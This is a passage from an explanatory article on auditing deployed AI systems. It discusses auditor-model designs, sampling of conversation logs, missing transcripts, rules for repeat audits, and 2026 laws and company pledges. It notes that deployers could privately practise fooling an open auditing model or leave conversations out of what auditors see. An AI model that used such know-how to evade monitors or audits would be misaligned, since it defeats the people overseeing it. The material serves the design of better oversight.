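In a related idea, the "auditor in a box", both sides sign a plan that fixes the auditing model, its instructions and what it may release, which could be a single yes or no. If the model is openly available, each side can inspect it, but the deployer can also practise fooling it in private. A company that the model wrongly flags could appeal by submitting more evidence to the same box.

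In Rowstron's design, too, the deployer supplies the files, so the AI reviewer can't find a conversation that the pharmacy left out. Giving the reviewer the randomly drawn transcripts from the protected log would at least prevent the pharmacy from choosing which recorded conversations are reviewed.

### When a record is missing or an audit fails

If a sampled transcript is missing, Zhao's rule leaves the case undecidable, while the financial rule counts it as a deviation. Zhao would also report the lost log as a separate finding, because losing it is a record-keeping failure whatever it contained.

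The auditor can combine the two rules. Suppose she samples 1,000 conversations, finds one violation and can't obtain nine of the transcripts. She can report that between 0.1% and 1.0% of the sampled conversations contain violations, and use the higher figure to decide whether the pharmacy passes, without accusing it of nine specific violations.

The consequences should also depend on the cause and pattern of the losses. One damaged disk might justify a repair and a larger sample next month. Repeated losses, or losses concentrated in conversations about medicines, would justify suspending the assistant until the logger works reliably.

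After failing an audit, a deployer will want to fix its system and try again. Each new attempt gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 audits in which 30% of the systems, on average, were just bad enough that they should have failed. He compared three rules for repeat attempts:

| Rule | Acceptable systems that passed | Sequences with at least one wrong pass |
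|---|---|---|
| Use the same test every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the permitted risk of a wrong pass each time | 21% | 1% |
| Let the permitted risk grow after a pass and shrink after a failure | 92% | 34% |

Halving the risk keeps out bad systems but soon makes it almost impossible for good ones to pass. deVadoss views the third rule more favourably because it mathematically guarantees a limit on wrong passes as a share of all passes. In this simulation, though, repeating the same test did better on both measures in the table and had a lower share of wrong passes, so the case for the third rule rests on its guarantee.

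A regulator also has to consider what replaces a suspended system. Suppose the assistant fails in 8% of conversations and a telephone line staffed by pharmacists fails in 1%. Switching prevents seven failures per 100 conversations. If staffing 100 calls costs more than the harm from seven failures, the switch does more harm than good, but a regulator who counts only failures will record an improvement.

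deVadoss suggests giving each approval an expiry date with legal force. In US law, breaking a safety rule can itself establish negligence if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a regulation required an expiry date, a company that kept running its system past that date would have broken a duty it had filed in advance. Cloud companies, payment firms and insurers could also refuse to serve a deployer without a current approval. That would make them enforcers too, and deVadoss leaves open who would supervise them.

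### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the records. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 26(6) requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article gives an auditor the right to choose a sample, protects a detection threshold or requires records backed by secure hardware.

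These duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems, 16 months later than first planned (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), and in August 2028 for regulated products. The Annex III uses include employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A pharmacy's customer chat might fall into neither group.

The Act also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. deVadoss criticises this process for setting no confidence level or expiry date, though a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

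Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires independent audits of large AI developers rather than deployers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

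Annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has met its obligations under the Act. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer still hires its own auditor, who may therefore hesitate to upset a client.

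LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill's provisions on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing results, but does not mention auditor-chosen samples, protected thresholds or hardware-backed records. The reference to auditing standards might lead auditors to choose their own samples, as they do in financial audits, but they could audit internal controls without sampling users' conversations.

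California regulates the auditors through a law enacted on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must sign their reports and avoid interests that could impair their independence. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

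Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft of the bill would also have barred them from accepting a job there for 12 months after the audit. The official digest of the final law doesn't mention this waiting period or any of the three technical controls.

### The September 2026 pledges

Some AI companies have promised outside access without waiting for these laws. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

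By early October, it was unclear how far either company had carried out its pledge. An evaluator inside a company could look for systems that bypass the log, which an auditor who receives only signed records can't do. Her independence would depend on who chooses and pays her, which systems she can inspect, and whether she can publish a finding the company dislikes.
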